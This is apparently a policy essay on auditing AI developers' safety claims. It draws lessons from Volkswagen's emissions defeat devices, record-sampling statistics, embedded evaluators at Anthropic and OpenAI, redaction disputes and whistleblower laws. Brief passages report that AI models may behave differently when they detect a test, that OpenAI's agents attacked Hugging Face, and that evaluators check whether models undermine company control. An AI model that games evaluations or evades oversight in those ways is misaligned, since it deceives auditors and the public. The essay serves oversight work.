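Even well-chosen audits fail if the auditor repeats a test that the company has learned to beat. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

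The software could do this because the test was always the same. The agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the clues the software used: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel hardly moves.

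*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), written for the Congressional Research Service, describes two ways American regulators later checked carmakers' claims about emissions. Carmakers had to test vehicles again after selling them, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. It picked these using test data, consumer complaints and random selection. Neither check showed a problem with the Volkswagens. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because every affected car had software that let it pass the standard test.

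The discovery came from a different test, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. The group had seen reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road, so it had researchers at West Virginia University fit two Volkswagens and a BMW with portable measuring equipment and drive them on ordinary roads in the United States. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. The BMW generally stayed within it, which made it hard to argue that the standard was technically impossible to meet.

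Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. The agencies kept investigating, and the company confessed in September 2015 after they demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of separate multi-billion-dollar settlements. Volkswagen had cheated for about six years before regulators exposed it. The regulators must have known about the trick, since Yacobucci notes that the EPA had been catching manufacturers with such devices since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen itself in 1973. A week after announcing the violations, the EPA told carmakers that it would start screening for the devices.

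An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended this. An auditor who reruns the developer's evaluation may get the same misleadingly low score. The auditor would do better to write new tasks, vary their format and compare the results with the model's behavior in ordinary use.

The right "road test" depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with weapons, the auditor can open ordinary customer accounts and try to get past the safeguards without identifying itself. This would provide little evidence for a claim that the underlying model lacks the ability to help. To test that claim, the auditor has to ask the developer for a version without the safeguards. The developer will then know that an audit is under way, but the auditor need not reveal which tasks it will set.

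### How far 59 records go

There are only a handful of large developers, and each releases a few major models a year, so a regulator can look at every developer and has little reason to choose among them at random. It can't read everything a developer produces, so it should sample the records behind each threshold claim. These include evaluation runs (a run is one execution of a test on one version of a model), transcripts of what the model wrote, and the company's internal decisions about the results.

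Suppose that a company has misreported 5 per cent of a large set of records. Each record drawn at random has a 95 per cent chance of being accurate. The chance that n records are all accurate is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the records are false, a random sample of 59 has just over a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record, and a sample of 58 falls just short. That chance depends heavily on the share of records that are false but hardly at all on the size of the whole set, as long as the set is large. A sample of 59 is therefore about as informative for a million transcripts as for 10,000.

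| False records in a set of 10,000 | Random records needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (10 per cent) | About 29 |
| 500 (5 per cent) | About 59 |
| 100 (1 per cent) | About 300 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The last row describes the case that matters most for many threshold claims. If a developer ran one test that showed the model crossing the threshold and then reported that run falsely, a random sample of 59 of the 10,000 records would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. The auditor could truthfully report a clean sample, and the public might take that as support for a false claim. A clean sample of 59 is good evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are false, but it is very little evidence about whether any particular record is false.

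The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record she examines. If she recognises only half of them, she needs 119 records instead of 59. She must also spread the sample across many runs, because 59 transcripts from the same run may all share one grading error, or all be free of it, and she would then learn little about the other runs.

### A sampling scheme for a threshold claim

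A random sample can miss the one record that decides a threshold claim. Such a claim usually depends on a fairly small number of decisions, such as discarding a score, regrading a test, stopping a run early or changing the trigger result. The auditor should read the records of all these decisions and randomly sample only the routine records, which are too numerous to read in full.

Suppose a developer supported its claim with 200 runs and 40,000 transcripts, and made 30 such decisions along the way. These figures are invented to give an idea of the work involved.

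| What the auditor examines | How many | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to discard, regrade, stop or repeat a test, or to change a trigger | All 30 | 120 |
| Runs that scored close to the trigger | All 10 | 20 |
| Other runs, traced from the raw output to the reported score | 50, at random | 100 |
| Transcripts, graded again without seeing the first grade | 300, at random from all runs | 50 |

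The total is 290 hours, or a little over seven weeks for one person and less than two for a team of four. A sample of 50 runs is enough because only 190 are left to draw from. If ten of those were false, the auditor would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. In the earlier example of a developer that discarded one of its four biology scores, an auditor following this scheme would certainly read about the discarded score, and would then ask whether anyone had checked the other three tests for the same flaw.

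The auditor should choose which runs to check only after the developer has filed a numbered list of its runs and a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the contents. The auditor should pick the numbers using a public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw, so that neither side can accuse the other of fixing the choice. The developer should then have to hand over the originals within a day or so. If it has weeks, its staff can prepare an explanation for each awkward record, though the fingerprints would stop them from changing the files unnoticed.

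A dishonest developer's best response is to leave the bad run off the list the auditor samples from, because then no sample, however large, can include it. The company might also stop writing its decisions down. Requiring it to explain in writing why it excluded each listed run would make a missing explanation a violation in itself, but the auditor would still need information from outside the company to find runs that were never listed.

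### Who could play the employer's part

An employer's wage report is useful because the employer keeps the record for its own purposes, sends it straight to the tax office and usually gains nothing by helping one worker cheat. No source in AI meets all three conditions and also measures whether a model is dangerous.

Companies that rent out computing power come closest to meeting the first condition, because they meter each customer's use for billing. If a developer's listed runs account for 50,000 hours of chip time but the provider's records for the testing team show 65,000, the auditor can ask about the other 15,000. The same records would help check whether a model's training crossed SB 53's computing threshold. But they don't show what the model could do, and the provider usually can't tell a safety test from other work unless the developer labels it. Some providers also aren't independent.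 Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent computing power from them.

Customers see how a model behaves in real work, which developers' tests may not capture. If several hospitals or software companies report that a model did something its developer had said it couldn't do, an auditor has good reason to investigate. But these reports aren't a random sample, because customers report what harms or annoys them, many don't want to publicize a failure, and someone who deliberately gets dangerous help from a model won't report it. A regulator could improve the data by having customers send serious reports straight to the regulator instead of through the developer.

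Government testing is the only one of these that directly measures the ability in question. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested developers' models before release under voluntary agreements. They employ their own specialists and can write tests that the developer hasn't seen. Their results would be most valuable as a second record if they sent their scores to the regulator before learning the developer's. Otherwise a government team that gets a surprising score may be tempted to adjust its method until its score matches the company's. The weakness of this testing is that a developer that can withdraw from an agreement can also influence what the testers examine and how long they have.

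Each of the three sources can reveal a different problem. Computing records can expose a missing test, customers can show that a test was unrealistic, and a government laboratory can contradict its result. The developer would still make many of the judgments, but evidence outside the company's own files could expose an insider who falsified a result.

### Random and unannounced checks in the AI laws

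As of December 2026, no American frontier AI law appears to require random or unannounced checks of threshold claims. SB 53 doesn't provide for an official to pick a test run and ask for the raw output, and New York's law doesn't appear to either. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't appear to make auditors choose records at random or visit unannounced, and the reported terms of the White House accord don't mention random selection. Evaluators who work inside a company could check records without warning if their agreements with the company allow it.

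The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, but it would normally use them for a stated reason. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model if the documents it has received are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Selection is therefore based on risk and complaints. The company also gets notice, because the Commission's request for access must give the purpose and set a deadline. Article 60 lets national authorities make unannounced inspections during real-world trials of certain high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but the act provides no equivalent check on a company's judgment that its model can't help build a biological weapon.

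Developers would object to unannounced visits by strangers to a laboratory that holds valuable model weights and transcripts about pathogens. The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem by clearing people in advance instead of agreeing on dates. Under 10 CFR 50.70, American nuclear plants must give properly identified inspectors who meet the security and radiation protection rules immediate access, equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A state could clear a few auditors in the same way and let them choose the day of the visit and the numbers of the records to check.

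## Who audits, who pays and what auditors may see

A good sample is useless if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems in it, or if the company can delete findings before anyone else reads them. Whoever sets up an audit must decide who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, who may edit the report and who checks the auditor. Gujarat's pollution regulator once changed several of these arrangements at once, and economists measured the effects.

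### When plants stopped choosing their auditors

Since the 1990s Gujarat has required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme had some safeguards, including a limit on how many years an auditor could work for the same plant.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They chose 233 plants at random, randomly assigned auditors to them and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. The other 240 plants hired auditors as before. Under the new system, staff from engineering colleges checked a random sample of the auditors' readings by going to the same plants and measuring the same pollutants again. In the second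 year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

The old audits greatly understated pollution. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't.

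Emissions at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish once it knew about them.

Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from finding more honest auditors. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. In 2015 the regulator rewrote its audit rules along similar lines.

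A made-up example shows why the three changes work well together. Suppose an audit firm makes $2 million a year from one client and expects to keep it for five years. If the client can dismiss the firm, an unfavourable report puts $10 million at risk. If a regulator assigns the work, the firm loses no money whatever it reports, so it may not try very hard. Now suppose the regulator also repeats one test in five and bars any firm it catches reporting a failed test as a pass. Hiding one failure then costs the firm $2 million on average and gains it nothing.

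### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to use embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

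In both cases the company selected its evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must review the people Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who will handle a company's secrets, but a regulator could do it instead.

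Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Ties like these are hard to avoid in a small field, and METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice this year, but the public has to take METR's independence largely on trust.

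Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they are there by law. Even legal authority may not be enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he reported that examiners had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years could easily become deferential too, which is a good reason to rotate them.

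The companies pay most of these evaluators no fee. Anthropic pays METR nothing for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic does give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Transluce also takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs.

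This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator can still depend on a company for access. METR's influence comes partly from seeing what others can't, so an evaluator that loses access has much less to offer donors. Relying on donations also limits how much work an evaluator can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which covered a single question, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. That is about 28 weeks of one person's work, nearly four times what the sampling scheme in the previous section would need. Doing the same for every threshold at six companies would take a much larger and steadier source of money, such as a levy on developers paid into a central pool.

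Goodfire's role is different, because it will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps its client fix problems, and that the client reportedly tried to buy, should not also certify that those problems are gone.

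### What the evaluators can see

Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst risks. A model may already be dangerous while the company is using it internally, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Risk also depends on company procedures that a tester who sees only the model can't check, such as whether monitors cover every place where a model is running.

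METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Two months before the announcement, METR had begun assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models itself.

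The company's records were probably more useful than the models for that question. But an evaluator checking a claim that a model can't help to build a weapon needs to use the model. METR had this kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating companies let it use their most capable internal models and read the reasoning that the models wrote out before answering.

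OpenAI gives each assessor a narrower scope:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can use a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read a large number of transcripts.
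- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). It sets its own priorities within that run. The two also plan a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says the same of the whole programme and concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, though he is glad it exists and thinks OpenAI picked good partners. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.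 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A company has legitimate reasons to limit access. Slack contains personal messages, legal advice and secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and each new person with access to a model's internals is another target for thieves. But the limits on assessors' conversations with employees are harder to defend, because OpenAI has already screened the assessors. An auditor looking for a discarded test result needs to hear from the employee who objected, who may not want management to know they spoke.

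OpenAI's four assessments concern whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. None directly checks a threshold claim about weapons or cyberattacks. METR did check a threshold claim when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which led to the disagreement described earlier about whether the AI research threshold had been crossed.

### Who may edit the report

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Under the October terms, quoted in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

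The assessment that METR published three weeks later had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could still state its broad conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The heavy redactions matter because METR's estimate depended on judgment. Its main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about two, partly because of evidence that readers can't see, and acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

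OpenAI's assessors work under different restrictions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and no log shows it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

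Anthropic's case for redaction is stronger than a general appeal to trade secrets. The missing evidence was about how AI speeds up AI research, so publishing it could help other developers go faster and add to the risk METR was assessing. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, made this argument while admitting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Information about weapons tests could also help someone build a weapon.

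The company decides what is too sensitive to publish, even though it has a great deal to lose from bad news. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion while METR was doing its work. Evidence that would help a competitor may also show that a threshold has been crossed, and readers can't tell which reason led to a redaction.

Companies can also keep information from competitors without keeping it from everyone. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), writing for the company on 4 December, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A parliamentary committee may be poorly suited to keeping trade secrets, but bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors regularly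 read confidential documents, and an AI regulator could do the same.

A fairer procedure would let the company propose redactions and have someone with security clearance, whom the company did not choose, rule on them within a fixed time. Because the field moves quickly, much of the commercial information will lose its value within a year, so commercial redactions could lapse then unless the company shows that the information is still valuable.

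### Who audits the auditor

No AI arrangement has anything like Gujarat's back-checks, so if METR misread Anthropic's data, no second team would check the same data and find the mistake.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge their conclusions instead of trusting them. This would show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and the science is too young. In her view, the world most needs more evidence about the risks.

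Her remedy is weakest in the highest-stakes cases, because companies will redact the most sensitive evidence. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic left out far more.

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report shows how useful a second reader can be. METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the report's argument ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before replacing researchers entirely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests. When Anthropic prepared corrections, METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what the company had first got wrong. Someone outside METR should review METR's own work in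 the same way.

Accounting offers a model for overseeing auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and paid for it with a levy on those companies and on brokers. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is lower. Even so, the auditors were established firms applying detailed standards, and AI evaluators have neither a long record nor settled standards.

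Back-checking an AI evaluation is harder than taking a second reading from a chimney, because models change and two competent teams may draw out different abilities from the same model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A regulator could start with the parts that are easy to repeat. A second team could regrade a random tenth of the transcripts, or rerun one test on a saved copy of the model, without seeing the first team's result. METR and Apollo will both be at OpenAI, so the company could try this cheaply by having each repeat a small part of the other's work.

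### The White House accord and federal testing

The White House accord sets few requirements for the outside auditors that its signatories have agreed to hire by 31 December. Each company chooses its own auditors, and the reported terms do not appear to guarantee them a minimum level of access or a right to publish. OpenAI presents its four assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If so, a company can comply by letting a few people see a narrow part of its work for six weeks.

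The federal government also examines some models itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

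Government testers don't depend on a company's goodwill the way METR does, and the government can act on what they find. But the public learns almost nothing from them. In November, The Information reported that officials would not release information about their testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A secret test may stop a dangerous release, but it can't make a company's public safety claim more credible, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every developer alike.

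| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who may edit | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random draw | Central pool | Emissions at the plant | Not the plant | Engineering colleges, by back-check |
| External review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | METR's donors, when METR does it | The full or nearly full risk report | Anthropic may redact | Nobody |
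| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment | About what the company's risk team sees | Anthropic, in set categories | Nobody |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing | A scope agreed with each | OpenAI may request redactions | Nobody, though a board committee gets Transluce's full report |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Apparently each company | Apparently up to each company | Apparently up to each company | Nobody named |
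| Federal pre-release access | The government | Taxpayers | Models up to 30 days before release | The government | Nobody known |

Gujarat's reform assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool, back-checked their results and tied their pay to accuracy. The AI arrangements have none of these features except, in part, the independent funding. METR and Transluce don't take fees from the companies they assess, and taxpayers fund the federal testers, but no common pool pays for audits.

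Random assignment would be possible even with few qualified evaluators. A regulator could approve five organisations and randomly assign one to each developer every year, excluding any with a conflict of interest. The developer could object for stated reasons, such as a security problem, but could not pick the replacement.

### California's second attempt

The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement in September. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had followed its own safety framework and where the framework was too unclear to tell. Identifying unclear passages would have been useful in the dispute over OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex.

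Even under the July draft, developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. The draft would have produced a yearly document and someone to question about it, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect that auditors would often have contradicted their clients.

In 2026 California turned to the auditors themselves. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI developers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither restores the yearly audit. The public can use the register to see who does this work, and the state could one day assign auditors from it. In the 2025 version of AB 1405, the public could also use the register to report an auditor's misconduct. But complaints are a weak substitute for back-checks, because few people outside an audit know enough to complain about it.

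It is harder to decide what a developer should get in return for submitting to verification. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, a developer could have used its model's certificate to defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill changed considerably after that, so the 2026 law may not give developers the same protection.

Legal protection would give companies a strong reason to invite auditors in, which matters when the law doesn't require them to. It would also make a lenient auditor far more valuable. Suppose a certificate saves a developer $50 million in expected damages, and a strict auditor would refuse it while a lax one would grant it. The developer would pay the lax auditor several million dollars more, and auditors would soon learn that developers pay more for leniency. If a state offers such protection, it should choose the auditor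 itself, pay it from a levy and repeat some of its tests. It should also withdraw the protection from any developer that kept relevant evidence from the auditor.

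## Protecting and rewarding insiders who report

An auditor can't sample a test run that the developer left off its list, but the people who ran the test know it happened. They also know who asked for a second grading and what colleagues said when the team threw out the first result. When a team has talked itself into a convenient answer, nearly all the evidence is in the company's files and its employees' memories.

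A falsehood is harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 5 per cent if five people know and 87 per cent if 200 do. Anthropic has promised to share its unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can compare it with the public version. In practice, employees watch what happens to the first colleague who reports, so mistreating that person may deter the rest.

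Insiders who report also reduce the fine needed to deter a lie. In the earlier example, the fine had to exceed $1 billion because the developer had only a 10 per cent chance of being penalised. If protected employees raised that chance to 30 per cent, a fine of about $333 million would be enough.

### What a whistleblower law has to settle

Legislators first have to decide whom to protect, and narrow definitions have failed before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud against shareholders. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley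 also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

A whistleblower law must also specify which reports it protects. Most American laws protect reports of illegal conduct, a category that is easy to define but excludes dangers that no law yet forbids. Some also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, a phrase from the law for federal employees that courts have interpreted for decades.

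The law must also specify who may receive the report. A manager can fix a problem fastest but may have caused it. A regulator can investigate but may lack the expertise, and a journalist can put pressure on both but may publish something dangerous. Most laws protect people who report to managers and officials but give little or no protection to those who go to the press.

Employees rarely know all the facts, so a law that protected only accurate reports would deter almost everyone from reporting. The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects an employee who turns out to be wrong if someone with the same information could reasonably have thought the same.

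If the company retaliates, the employee has to prove why it acted. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. Many laws therefore require an employee to show only that reporting contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

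Finally, the law can pay people who report. The SEC does this, but none of the laws and bills written for AI does.

| | California, SB 53 | Federal AI whistleblower bill | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Any individual with original information |
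| What | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger | A breach of the act | A possible breach of securities law |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities and some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and some colleagues | The company or authorities; the public in some cases | The SEC |
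| Belief | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders and legal fees, on top of other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Set by each country | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Award | None | None | None | 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |

### Do awards work?

The oldest large American award scheme is the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War and lets private people sue on the government's behalf when somebody has defrauded it. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. She receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if it does, and 25 to 30 per cent if she wins without it. The defendant owes three times the government's loss. If a hospital overcharged the government by $10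 million, it could owe $30 million, of which the whistleblower would get $4.5 million to $9 million.

In the year to September 2025, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the False Claims Act, and the Justice Department reported a record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the act. Most of the money came from cases that whistleblowers had started. But in 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled these suits unconstitutional because they give private people too much government power without a proper appointment, and the government appealed.

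Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one of them.

The best-known evidence that money matters comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who had brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 per cent of detections, more than the media or industry regulators (13 per cent each), auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent).

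Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The government pays many health-care bills, so the False Claims Act offers an award for reporting fraud there. Health care might differ in other ways, such as having more professionals with ethical duties to patients, and the sample contained few health-care cases. But the gap is large, and employees' share of detections did not rise after Sarbanes-Oxley gave them legal protection without an award.

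Whistleblower awards appear to prevent fraud as well as expose it. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used as a comparison group companies whose employees could already earn awards under state laws because state pension funds held the companies' shares. The SEC's programme changed little for these companies. After it began, the likelihood of accounting fraud at companies newly exposed to whistleblower awards fell by 12 to 22 per cent relative to the comparison group. Nobody can count undetected fraud, so any such estimate rests partly on assumptions.

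In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Leder-Luis measured deterrence more directly by tracking government spending on particular medical treatments after whistleblowers sued over them. Four sets of cases that settled for $1.9 billion appeared to save about $19 billion over five years, because other providers also stopped billing improperly. He chose successful cases, so the average suit probably saves much less. Billing records also show a change in behaviour almost at once, whereas no similar record exists for how honestly AI companies interpret their tests.

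### Weak tips, bypassed managers and lost careers

Awards attract bad tips as well as good ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid awards to 47 people that year. A state attorney general's office with three specialists could not read 25,000 tips about AI models and might miss an important one.

Larger rewards do not seem to lead to a lot of worthless cases, though. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, compared parts of the United States where court rulings had made False Claims Act awards easier or harder to win. Where the rulings favoured whistleblowers, people filed more suits, the government investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended in settlements. Whistleblowers need lawyers, and lawyers who are paid only if they win turn away weak cases.

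Employers also fear that awards will tempt staff to go straight to a regulator with problems that a manager could have fixed in a day. That would be a real loss. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, and found that companies with more reports later paid less in government fines and faced fewer serious lawsuits. More reports may mean that employees trust the internal hotline.

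The SEC's rules give employees reasons to report internally first. If an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of telling her company, the SEC treats her report as if she had made it on the day she told the company, and using the company's own reporting system can increase her award. About four in five insiders who have received awards had first raised the matter at work. Retaliation law, however, encourages employees to go to the SEC first. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation protection in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only her boss must rely on older, weaker law.

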